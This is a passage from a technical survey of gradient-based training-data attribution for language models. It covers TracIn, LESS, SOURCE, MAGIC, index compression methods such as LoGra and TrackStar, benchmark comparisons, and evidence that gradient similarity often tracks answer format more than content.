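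The derivation also assumes small steps and plain gradient descent. Real training uses batches, and there is no obvious way to divide a batch's exact effect among its examples. But the first-order estimate can be split by giving each of the b examples in a batch its own dot product divided by b. Momentum is harder to handle because it carries an example's gradient into later steps that use other examples. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls it unrealistic to assume single-example batches and no momentum.

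TracIn scores also do not predict how retraining without an example would change the model. If a dataset contains two copies of a document, deleting one may change nothing, since the model can learn the same thing from the other. An accurate estimate of the effect of removal would then be near zero for each copy, whereas TracIn assigns influence to both. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it is one for an auditor who wants to find every copy of a harmful document.

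### LESS: adapting TracIn to instruction tuning

Developers usually fine-tune language models with the Adam optimiser, which divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. This rescaling can reverse the sign of an example's influence. Suppose the gradient is (4, 1) on a training example and (1, −2) on the query. Their dot product is 2, so a plain gradient step would lower the query loss. If past gradients have typically been four times as large in the first parameter as in the second, Adam rescales the training gradient to about (1, 1). Its dot product with the query gradient is then −1, so the step raises the query loss.

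In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) corrected for this by replacing the training gradient with the update that Adam would make. They wanted to choose fine-tuning data for a target skill, given only a handful of examples of it. Scoring the candidates requires checkpoints from training, but the training data has not been chosen yet, so they first trained the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the candidates for four epochs (passes through the data) and saved a checkpoint after each. They then computed the Adam update for every candidate at each checkpoint and compressed it to 8,192 numbers.

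The target set can be very small. For TydiQA, a question-answering benchmark, it has nine examples, one for each language. LESS averages the gradients within each subtask, here a language, and takes the cosine between that average and each candidate's update. It weights the cosines by the learning rate and sums them over the four checkpoints. A candidate's final score is its highest score on any subtask, and the top 5% of candidates become the training set.

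LESS uses cosine similarity so that a candidate's rank does not depend on the length of its answer. Long answers tend to have smaller gradients, because averaging over tokens partly cancels token gradients that point in different directions. If 100 token gradients each had norm 1 and were all at right angles to each other, their average would have norm 0.1, while the gradient of a one-token answer would still have norm 1. The dot product would therefore favour short answers, and Xia and colleagues found that this made the selected data markedly worse. Kim and colleagues later found that even with cosine similarity, the selections over-represent the target's answer format.

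The table shows Llama-2-7B's average scores on three benchmarks. In every row but the last, the model was fine-tuned on 5% of about 270,000 candidate examples.

| How the training data were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 46.0 |
| BM25 keyword search | 46.7 |
| Gradients of the pretrained model, with no warm-up | 46.2 |
| LESS with one checkpoint | 47.8 |
| LESS with four checkpoints | 49.3 |
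| LESS after a warm-up on all the candidates | 50.5 |
| All the data | 49.6 |

Selecting data with gradients from the pretrained model was hardly better than choosing at random, so most of the useful signal appeared only after some training on the candidates. The comparison is imperfect because the pretrained model came without Adam's running averages, so Xia and colleagues had to use plain gradients for it. Developers can do this warm-up training on a different model from the one they will eventually train. Data chosen with Llama-2-7B also improved a larger Llama model and Mistral-7B, which belongs to another family.

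Computing the gradients for LESS took 48 hours on one GPU, far longer than a keyword search would, but an auditor can reuse them for any number of targets. LESS scores have the same limits as TracIn scores. Xia and colleagues say the scores do not support counterfactual reasoning, and two duplicates would each receive the same high score even though the second adds little.

### Differentiating through the training run

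To predict the effect of removing a training example z, a method has to track how later training steps change z's contribution to the parameters. Suppose extra weight on z has shifted the parameters by a small amount d. The gradient at the shifted parameters differs by about Hd, where H is the Hessian of the current batch's loss, so the next step changes the shift from d to (I − ηH)d, where η is the learning rate. Later steps shrink the shift along directions of high curvature and mostly preserve it along directions of low curvature. Multiplying each contribution of z by the factors for all the later steps, then adding the results, gives the derivative of the final parameters with respect to the weight on z. This method, called unrolled differentiation, doesn't require training to have converged, unlike influence functions.

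In the four-point run H is 1, so each later step multiplies an earlier shift in θ by 0.9. The first step on the point 10 moved θ by 0.944, of which 0.619 remains after the four later steps. The second step on that point, the last of the run, moved θ by 0.834. Multiplying the total, 1.453, by the slope of the query loss at the end of training, 6.508, gives an influence of 9.46.

| Training point | TracIn | Unrolled differentiation | Rise in query loss after retraining without the point |
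|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.35 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| 2 | +0.05 | +0.94 | +1.03 |
| 3 | +1.45 | +1.91 | +2.08 |
| 10 | +11.25 | +9.46 | +11.07 |

Unrolling gets every sign right. Its estimates are slightly low because it extrapolates from a small change in weight to complete removal.

Unrolling a large model exactly would seem to require storing the parameters from every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, avoid this with a method called SOURCE. They divide training into a few segments and treat the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. If a segment has K steps of size η, a direction with curvature σ gets the multiplier

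(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

For steep directions, this is close to 1/σ, the multiplier in an influence function. For flat ones, it approaches ηK, because a short run can move the parameters only a limited distance. With ηK = 10 and σ = 0.01, the multiplier is 9.5, compared with 100 for an undamped influence function. Damping with λ = 1/(ηK) has nearly the same effect, giving 9.1. Damping, which practitioners otherwise set by hand, can therefore be justified as an approximation to the effect of limited training.

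Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments, with EK-FAC for the Hessians. This takes about six times as much compute as an ordinary EK-FAC influence function. They tested SOURCE with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the model's result on the query after retraining without each of many random subsets of the data. On networks with up to 120 million parameters, SOURCE scored higher than TracIn and influence functions on every task when each method used a single training run. It also did best on models trained for only three epochs, where influence functions did worse than TracIn.

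SOURCE can also attribute a final model's behaviour to an earlier stage of training. In one test, Bae and colleagues trained networks on one dataset and then another, and estimated how the first dataset had affected the final model's predictions on the second. SOURCE again performed strongly. An auditor tracing a fine-tuned model's behaviour to its pretraining data faces the same problem on a far larger scale.

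### MAGIC and the price of near-exact prediction

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates through training to compute the query's exact derivative with respect to the weight of every training example. It uses an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that works backwards from the query through every training step, keeping only a few intermediate states in memory and recomputing the others as needed.

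Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so that they can predict how this particular model would have turned out with different data, rather than how an average new model would. With 1% of the training images removed at random, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA, the LDS was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. In a later test, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*) measured a CIFAR-10 score of 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, the score was above 0.99 in both cases.

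These are by far the closest matches to retraining of any gradient method, but they are for small random removals. An auditor would more often want to remove every example of a certain kind, perhaps a fifth of the data, and the linear prediction gets worse as more data is removed. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, so that a slightly larger change in an example's weight has a proportionately larger effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth and need modification. One workaround is to start the analysis after the first few hundred steps, but this leaves the data from those steps out of the audit.

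MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each query, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. One query on CIFAR-10 took 15 minutes, and EK-FAC was at least 20 times slower. But EK-FAC's compute barely grows with the number of queries, whereas 500 queries with MAGIC would take as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

Chen and colleagues tried to use fewer passes than queries. One pass can handle any weighted sum of queries, so they ran 50 or 100 well-chosen sums and estimated the individual influences of 500 queries from the results. With 100 passes, the better of their two methods for predicting retraining reached an LDS of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the language model, about half of what MAGIC achieves. The amount of computation is therefore prohibitive mainly for an auditor who needs a separate explanation for each of many answers.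 An auditor investigating a single behaviour can average it over many prompts and run one pass. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC in much this way, to choose demonstrations that improve a single measure of performance.

### When only the final model is available

An outside auditor often has the training data and the finished model but not the checkpoints or the means to repeat the training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues consider this situation in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. They argue that such an auditor cannot measure what an example contributed during training, and should instead measure how sensitive the finished model is to it.

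They use further training as the standard for measuring sensitivity. They train from the final parameters on the full dataset, train again from the same parameters without z, and compare the query losses. This comparison cancels the effect of training for longer. They average over 100 random data orders, though 10 or 20 capture most of the benefit of averaging.

Gradient methods approximate this procedure. Suppose further training moves the parameters by Δ, with a penalty (λ/2)‖Δ‖² that keeps Δ small. Let g(z) be the gradient of example z and G the sum of all the training gradients. To first order, Δ is −G/λ with z in the training set and −(G − g(z))/λ without it. Removing z therefore changes Δ by g(z)/λ, and the dot product of this change with the query's gradient is the dot product of the two examples' gradients, divided by λ. This is also TracIn with the final model as its only checkpoint.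 Keeping the second-order terms gives a damped influence function instead.

Wei and colleagues tested these approximations on small networks for tabular data, an image classifier and a text classifier. The dot product usually matched further training well at first, but less well as training continued. Influence functions were steadier but never as accurate as the dot product at its best. Every method did much worse on the image and text models, and they concede that the scores there may not resemble further training at all. This is a poor result for auditors, because the models they most need to examine are far larger than the ones tested.

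Even a perfect measure of sensitivity can disagree with an example's contribution. At the end of the four-point run θ is 2.49, so another step on the point 1 would move it away from 9 and raise the query loss. But retraining without that point also gives a slightly higher query loss, because its first step moved θ toward 9.

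## Compressing gradients to search a whole training corpus

Storing the 14-gigabyte gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model for each of a million training examples would take

7 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 bytes × 10⁶ examples = 1.4 × 10¹⁶ bytes

or 14 petabytes, although the text of the examples might fit on a phone. An auditor could avoid storing the gradients by computing them again for every new batch of queries, as EK-FAC does. But Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, point out that one such pass over pretraining data often costs more than a million dollars. Methods for searching large corpora therefore usually make this pass once, compress each gradient, and keep the results as an index for later queries.

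### Random projection

Influence scores depend on dot products between gradients, so a compressed gradient is useful if it preserves these. Random projection multiplies each gradient by the same matrix P, which has k rows of random numbers, to produce k numbers. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (1, 2) have a dot product of 5, and each can be compressed to a single number by adding its entries with the same random signs. The signs (+, +) give 4 and 3, whose product is 12. The signs (+, −) give 2 and −1, whose product is −2. Reversing both signs changes neither product, so the average over all four choices is 5, the exact dot product. Products of mismatched entries, such as 3 × 2, are added half the time and subtracted the other half, so they cancel in the average.

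In general, if the entries of P are independent with mean 0 and variance 1/k, the average of PᵀP is the identity matrix. For two gradients g and h,

E[(Pg) · (Ph)] = gᵀ E[PᵀP] h = g · h

A single row can give a poor estimate, as 12 and −2 show, and using more rows reduces the error. For two gradients at right angles, the estimated cosine has a standard deviation of about 1/√k, or 0.016 when k is 4,096. Among a million unrelated examples, the highest score would then be about 0.08 by chance. A relevant example with a true cosine of 0.05 would rank below it. With k = 65,536, the highest chance score would be about 0.02.

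The usual guarantee for this method is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. If k is a large enough multiple of log n / ε², projecting n gradients to k dimensions will very probably preserve every distance between them to within a factor of 1 ± ε. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025) note in *GraSS* that the lemma does not fully justify using projection with influence functions, which also require an inverse Hessian. In practice, auditors compute the curvature from the projected gradients, so the matrix they invert has k rows and columns instead of billions.

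In experiments on CIFAR-10 images, *TRAK* (2023) projected each gradient down to 4,000 numbers and combined scores from 100 checkpoints. Training a large language model 100 times is too expensive, so later methods mostly kept the projection but used one model. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK's approximations separately. Treating the model as linear in its parameters causes substantial error, but the resulting scores still separate highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Projection can add significant error, and with too few dimensions the method may miss influential examples. The formal results apply to models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they are only suggestive for language models.

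### Compression inside each layer

For an 8-billion-parameter model and about 4,000 projected dimensions, the matrix P would take 128 terabytes. LoGra, the method of Choe and colleagues, avoids this by using the structure of linear layers. As described earlier, a layer's gradient is the sum over tokens of d_t a_tᵀ, where a_t is the layer's input and d_t is the gradient with respect to its output. LoGra compresses these two vectors separately with small random matrices Q and R, then multiplies the results:

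Σ_t (Q d_t)(R a_t)ᵀ = Q (Σ_t d_t a_tᵀ) Rᵀ

The software computes the left-hand side, so it never forms the full gradient that is projected on the right-hand side. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full gradient has 16.8 million entries. Compressing each vector to 32 numbers gives a 32 by 32 matrix with 1,024 entries. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the projection matrices take about 1 gigabyte in total. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of data, Choe and colleagues report up to 6,500 times the throughput of EK-FAC and a fivefold reduction in GPU memory.

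The two-sided projection can be noisier than an ordinary one of the same size. Suppose two one-token examples have the same output gradient but inputs at right angles, so the true dot product of their gradients is zero. The estimate then depends on the 32 numbers for the inputs, and its typical error is about 1/√32, or 0.18, relative to the gradients' lengths. An ordinary projection to 1,024 numbers would have an error of about 0.03. Combining many layers reduces this noise.

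GraSS speeds up the compression itself. Many networks use activation functions that set negative values to zero, which leaves many zeros in each example's gradient. The zeros are in different places for different examples, so averaging gradients over a batch loses this sparsity. Hu and colleagues first keep only a subset of the entries, chosen at random or by a short optimisation that tries to preserve the dot-product scores. They then skip the zeros and add each remaining entry, with a random sign, to one randomly chosen position in a shorter vector. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version for linear layers compressed gradients up to 165% faster than LoGra.

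Li, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *LoRIF* that LoGra spent 96% of its query time loading stored gradients in a test on GPT-2 small. To reduce storage, LoRIF approximates each compressed gradient matrix by the outer product of two vectors and stores only the vectors. A 32 by 32 matrix then takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The approximation works because different tokens' contributions to the gradient tend to be highly correlated.

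Approximating a compressed gradient with a single outer product loses a lot of information. In GPT-2 small and OLMo-3-7B, the approximation retained only 30% to 39% of the compressed gradient's squared length, compared with 55% to 74% in Apertus-70B. But it allows a larger projection in the same storage, since a 512 by 512 matrix stored as two vectors takes 1,024 numbers, the same as a full 32 by 32 matrix. Li and colleagues found that, for a given amount of storage, enlarging the projection improved the scores more than adding outer products. They also keep only the strongest directions of the curvature matrix, because the full matrix for one layer of GPT-2 small could exceed 80 gigabytes.

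### Testing scores without retraining a large model

Where retraining is practical, the standard test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS) from the previous section, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results of training on random subsets of the data. Researchers predict the result for a subset by adding up the influence scores of its examples. For GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues trained 500 models, five on each of 100 subsets containing half the data.

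*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the tail-patch test as a substitute for retraining, and researchers often use it for larger models. They train the finished model for one more step on an example that the method being tested ranked highly, then measure how much the probability of the query's answer rises. Li and colleagues use several top examples in a single step. The test takes very little computation, but it favours gradient methods because a gradient dot product already estimates the effect of one step. It also doesn't show whether the example mattered when the model first saw it.

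Li and colleagues checked the tail-patch test against LDS on GPT-2 small. The two measures rose together across the gradient methods, while representation similarity, which compares a model's internal activations on two texts, fit this trend least. The tail-patch test is therefore better for comparing gradient methods with each other than with other kinds of search. The table gives some of their results, with query times for 487 queries on GPT-2 small and 1,000 on the other models.

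| Model and measure | Method | Score | Storage (GiB) | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, LDS | EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2 | 20 hours |
| | Dot product, no curvature | 0.058 | 575 | 210 s |
| | LoGra | 0.312 | 575 | 211 s |
| | LoRIF, large index | 0.343 | 511 | 287 s |
| | LoRIF, small index | 0.207 | 17 | 26 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, tail-patch | LoGra | 0.55% | 1,639 | 782 s |
| | LoRIF, small index | 0.50% | 81 | 36 s |
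| | LoRIF, large index | 0.99% | 647 | 470 s |
| Apertus-70B, tail-patch | LoGra | 0.18% | 1,815 | 1,088 s |
| | LoRIF, large index | 0.39% | 1,335 | 844 s |

EK-FAC is still the most accurate on GPT-2 small, but it has to recompute the training gradients because it stores only curvature statistics. Using curvature matters more than the choice between LoGra and LoRIF, since the plain dot product, which ignores curvature, scores only 0.058 with the same storage as LoGra. With 17 GiB of storage, GraSS scores 0.097, less than half as much as LoRIF, but its main advantage is speed, which these scores don't measure. Li and colleagues made LoRIF's compression step 1.39 times as fast by adding a GraSS-style mask, with almost no loss of accuracy, although the mask lowered accuracy for a smaller index.

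Building the index takes far longer than searching it. Indexing 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for OLMo-3-7B took about 70 hours on one H200 GPU. Indexing 3.8 million examples for Apertus-70B took up to 200 hours on two GPUs, even after Li and colleagues cut each example to 512 tokens. Neither test covered a pretraining corpus.

Li and colleagues also tested how well the scores predict the effect of removing a single example, which is what influence functions were originally meant to predict. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 1,024 text sequences, then retrained it without each of 50 randomly chosen sequences in turn. Repeating this with 50 random seeds took 2,550 training runs. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra, so the scores ordered ordinary examples only roughly, even in a small experiment with results averaged over seeds.

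### TrackStar and the difference between stating a fact and teaching it

Chang and colleagues searched a full pretraining corpus, C4, which has 365 million passages of web text totaling 160 billion tokens. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4 and built an index with a method called TrackStar. The index took 87 terabytes, while full gradients at two bytes per entry would have taken 5.8 exabytes.

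TrackStar first divides each entry of a gradient by the optimiser's estimate of its typical size, so a few parameters with large gradients don't dominate. It then uses a two-sided projection to reduce the gradient to 65,536 numbers. Next, it corrects for curvature by multiplying the result by R^(−1/2), where R is built from outer products of the projected gradients. Both the training gradient and the query gradient get this correction, so their dot product has R⁻¹ between them, as in an influence function. Finally, it scales each vector to length 1, so the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity.

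Chang and colleagues compute R partly from the gradients of their queries, which are factual prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". Many of these prompts share the same wording, and when R was computed without the query gradients, passages that resembled that wording ranked highly whatever the fact was. Including the query gradients reduces the weight of gradient directions that the queries have in common.

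The test used 5,415 facts. A separate language model judged whether each retrieved passage stated the fact, and the tail-patch test measured the passage's effect on the model. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the first passage that states the fact. If that passage always ranked second, the method would score 0.5. The comparison included BM25, which ranks passages by keywords, and Gecko, which compares general-purpose text embeddings.

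| Method | MRR | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 points |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that raise the probability of the answer. Part of TrackStar's advantage may come from the tail-patch test's bias towards gradient methods. But passages that do state the fact also score low on this test. In a second experiment, with 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia, a training step on a sentence known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.90 points for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

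Some of those choices suggest how the model reached its answer. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top two passages were about a professor and a singer who were also called Alemayehu. The model may have inferred an Ethiopian city from the name. Other results were noise, such as a podcast advertisement retrieved for the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit. A search of the final model can also miss the passages that taught it common facts, because it may learn those facts early in training, after which their gradients become small. TrackStar found more passages that stated the fact as models grew and trained for longer, though it still did much worse than BM25 at this.

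Scaling gradients to length 1 made the largest difference, because the dot product tended to retrieve long, irrelevant passages. The size of the search also mattered. TRAK's MRR was 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it only 300 distractors per query, but fell to 0.001 when they searched all 19.6 million sentences. Success with a small pool of candidates is therefore poor evidence that a method will work on a whole corpus.

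A later test on small models gave a very different result. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained GPT-2-style models, had them generate sentences, and measured how much a gradient step on the retrieved text changed each sentence's probability. For a model trained on Wikipedia, the average change was 159% with BM25's top choice, 3.9% with TrackStar's, and 1.6% with a randomly chosen text. They suggest that the generated sentences shared many words with the training text, which would help BM25. They also left out TrackStar's adjustment for the queries and counted falls in probability as well as rises.

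DABGO makes two copies of the model, trains one towards the generated text and the other away from it, and ranks training examples by the difference in their loss between the two copies. It requires no gradients for the training examples. The paper that introduced DABGO tested it by retraining, using four passages generated by a model trained on books. Removing the examples that DABGO ranked highest raised the loss more than removing those chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. The test was small, but it is a reason not to assume that TrackStar's advantage on C4 will carry over to other models and queries.

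### Which layers to use

Using only some of a model's layers reduces computation and storage, but researchers disagree about which ones to use. Grosse and colleagues left out the attention layers, while TrackStar uses everything except the token embeddings, the layer that converts tokens into vectors. Yeh and colleagues (2022) had recommended that layer because its gradients showed little cancellation. When the gradients of different examples are large but mostly cancel, a layer's weights hardly change in training, yet the layer can still contribute large influence scores.

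Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested this with four language models of up to 7 billion parameters and eight language-understanding datasets with added noise. They computed influence separately for the embeddings, four groups of attention layers and the final classification layer. For each of these, they removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest influence on correct predictions, retrained the model and measured its accuracy, repeating each test with 10 random seeds. The middle attention layers worked better than the embeddings, and the amount of cancellation did not reliably predict which layers would work well. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, leave out the embeddings and the output layer, which they found noisy.

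Vitel and Chhabra also question averaging scores across layers. Suppose lower scores indicate more harmful examples, and three layers give one example scores of −1, −1 and 5 and another 1, 1 and −2. The averages are 1 and 0, so the second example looks more harmful, although the first has the lower score in two of the three layers. Adding up ranks, or having each layer vote for its lowest-scoring examples, prevents one layer from deciding the result. These methods often gave better accuracy after retraining than averaging did. The experiments tested noisy data in classification tasks, so the best layers for tracing a fact or a harmful answer could be different.

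### How gradient search compares with cheaper methods

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests attribution methods on practical tasks instead of on their ability to predict the results of retraining. In one task, a method must find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations, using other unsafe examples as queries. A harder version adds safe refusals of harmful requests to the harmless data. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high only if most of the top-ranked examples are unsafe.

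Another task is to find the training examples that taught a model a fact. BM25 has an advantage in most such tests because the query and the evidence use the same names. Jiao and colleagues remove this advantage by consistently replacing names in the evidence, for example changing Microsoft to Google, so that the model learns a false fact. Recall@50 is the share of relevant examples that appear in the top 50. The table gives results for Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model.

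| Method | Unsafe examples, AUPRC | With refusals added | Altered facts, recall@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | – | – | 0.305 |
| Representation similarity | 0.672 | 0.498 | 0.376 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.522 | 0.326 | 0.466 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.584 | 0.466 | 0.493 |
| LESS | 0.704 | 0.515 | 0.500 |
| EK-FAC | 0.571 | 0.313 | 0.465 |
| WildGuard safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 | – |

Gradients were clearly useful for finding the altered facts. WildGuard was better than the gradient methods at finding unsafe examples, and adding refusals hardly affected it. The gradient methods often misidentified refusals as unsafe examples because the two are similar in style. With Llama-3.1-8B, representation similarity had almost the same recall as gradient cosine on the altered facts (0.625 against 0.626). It also scored far higher than LESS on unsafe examples when there were no refusals (0.989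 against 0.627).

Using gradients to choose training data did not justify the extra computation either. A billion-parameter model pretrained for 30,000 steps, then trained briefly on data chosen by gradient cosine, averaged 50.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 49.8% for random data. BM25 did as well as gradient cosine, and a classifier that rates the educational value of text reached 50.6%. Jiao and colleagues estimate that gradient cosine required 11 times as much computation as random selection, and the classifier only 1.07 times as much. When Llama-3-8B was fine-tuned for three separate benchmarks, LESS did no better than random selection on any of them, although Xia and colleagues had reported gains with an older model.

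Where gradients help, a smaller model may be able to imitate them. Kachler and colleagues train a small text encoder, Influcoder, to reproduce gradient-cosine rankings on a sample of the data. It has 68 million parameters and scores examples 35 times as fast as LoGra does on a model with 4 billion parameters. On the altered facts from DATE-LM, Influcoder reached a recall of 0.460 in 7 seconds, plus 462 seconds of setup, while LESS reached 0.499 in 2,606 seconds. Influcoder's accuracy drops sharply on data unlike its training sample, which is a serious drawback for an auditor who does not know in advance what the bad examples look like.

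## Whether gradient similarity tracks content or format

Refusals were confused with unsafe examples in the DATE-LM tests, which shows that examples with similar gradients do not necessarily have similar content. Researchers disagree about what similar gradients usually mean. Xia and colleagues wrote that LESS goes beyond surface cues and finds examples of the reasoning skills that a target task requires. Wang and colleagues (2024) shuffled the labels of one dataset, which keeps the answer format but breaks the link between question and answer. Kim and colleagues report that the gradients early in fine-tuning still followed the format.

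Ordinary benchmarks cannot show whether gradient similarity tracks content or format, because the two are correlated in them. For instance, tests of factual knowledge tend to be multiple-choice, so a method that matched examples only by their answer letters would appear to match them by the knowledge they test.

### Changing the task and the format separately

Kim and colleagues took questions from five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and the output of computer code. They wrote the answers to each in seven formats, grouped into three classes: two judgement formats (True/False and Yes/No), four multiple-choice formats with different labels (A–D, a–d, W–Z and 1–4), and JSON, a structured data format. With the resulting 35 datasets, they could compare pairs that shared only a task or only a format. They computed gradients for 64 examples from each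 dataset, using eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They left out the gradients for the tables that convert between tokens and vectors, so that shared answer tokens would not by themselves make two gradients similar.

For two datasets A and B, let c(A, B) be the average cosine between an example's gradient from A and one from B. If the gradients within each dataset vary a lot, this average will be low even when the two datasets' typical directions agree. Kim and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the datasets' internal similarity:

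corrected cosine = c(A, B) / √(c(A, A) × c(B, B))

Here c(A, A) is the average cosine between different examples in A. If c(A, A) and c(B, B) were both 0.2 and c(A, B) were 0.08, the corrected cosine would be 0.4.

The corrected cosine was about 0.4 for datasets with different tasks but the same class of format. It was about 0 for datasets with the same task but different classes of format, no higher than for datasets that shared neither. This pattern held at every stage of training examined, from early pretraining checkpoints to finished assistants, so choosing a different checkpoint would not avoid the problem. One plausible reason is that part of each gradient makes the model more likely to give the right kind of answer, regardless of which answer is correct. This would also explain why A–D aligns with 1–4, although the two formats share no answer tokens.

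The result is strong evidence against interpreting gradient similarity as a sign of shared skill, at least for short answers like these. It is weaker evidence about specific content, because each trivia question is about a different fact, and any part of a gradient specific to one fact would have little effect on an average over 4,096 pairs of examples. Two examples about the same fact could still have similar gradients.

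Kim and colleagues also examined the data that LESS had selected for three benchmarks. Each selection contained 13,533 examples from a pool of about 270,000, which included none of the benchmarks' own data. For MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. For BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common, and for TydiQA, short answers were 1.9 times as common. Letter answers were still only about 3% of the MMLU selection because they made up just 0.9% of the pool. Long free-form answers changed more, from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the MMLU selection.

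Examples selected for their format may still be good training data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that examples in the target's format often raise benchmark scores, and they dispute only the explanation for the gains that LESS reports. A model that loses marks by writing a paragraph when a multiple-choice test expects a letter needs examples of letter answers. But a harmless example that ranks highly because it shares the numbered-list format of some harmful advice would mislead an auditor looking for the source of that advice.

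### Tracing facts when keywords do not help

Research on facts shows that gradients can carry specific content. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first quantitative benchmark for tracing facts to training examples. The researchers fine-tuned the language model mT5 on sentences with a name masked out, then tried to identify which sentences had taught it a given fact. The candidates for each query were all the sentences that stated the fact and up to 300 distractors. A hundred of these had the same answer as the query, because gradient methods tended to retrieve examples with matching answers whatever the fact was.

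In a second version, Akyürek and colleagues used invented facts about entities with numbers for names. Each name had several forms, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", to reduce the overlap in wording between a query and the sentences that stated its fact. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| Match the answer only | 0.145 | 0.365 |
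| BM25 keyword search | 0.776 | 0.877 |
| Similarity of internal activations | 0.643 | 0.996 |
| TracIn with cosine | 0.624 | 1.000 |

Keyword search did best on real facts, as it later did against TrackStar on the C4 corpus, but it did worse than both model-based methods on invented facts. TracIn also did far better than matching answers, so the gradients contained more than the identity of the answer. TracIn only had to rank a few hundred candidates, which makes the perfect score less impressive.

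The invented facts also reduced a second problem, which Akyürek and colleagues call saturation. If a model already knows a fact before fine-tuning, its loss on that fact is close to zero, and so are the gradients. For the real facts, they tried to avoid this by using only queries that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. Even so, TracIn scored only 0.486 with checkpoints from fine-tuning, compared with 0.624 with checkpoints from pretraining. Because the invented facts reduced both saturation and the overlap in wording, the experiment cannot show how much each had lowered the gradient methods' scores.

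### Removing a construction and trying to find it again

A model may not have learned a fact from a particular training sentence that states it. The experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues avoids this problem by using only test items that a model gets right when trained with the relevant sentences and wrong when trained without them.

The table gives the results for the four grammatical constructions with 5.6 billion tokens of training data. Accuracy is the share of sentence pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50%. The last three columns give the share of the ten most influential sentences that contain the construction.

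| Construction | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, construction removed | Gradient cosine | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 12% | 20% | 30% |

BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives, which are easy to find by their spelling. It matched K-FAC on questions such as "Which girls ran?" and did worse than the best gradient method on the other two constructions. The amount of training data made little difference to the gradient results except for reflexives, where the smaller models gave better results. But in the smallest model, trained on 68 million tokens, removing the reflexive sentences raised accuracy from 58.1% to 61.7%, so there is little reason to think it had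 learned reflexives from them.

Some of the test items probably changed by chance. In the largest model, removing reflexives turned 354 correct answers wrong and 103 wrong answers correct. For sentences like "There are few cars", the numbers were 69 and 1. If chance alone produces about as many losses as gains, more than a quarter of the reflexive losses were unrelated to the removed sentences, and no attribution method could have traced them there. Sindlinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter requirements for counting an item as learned. In nearly every setting, the scores pointed to the construction more often for learned items than for the others.

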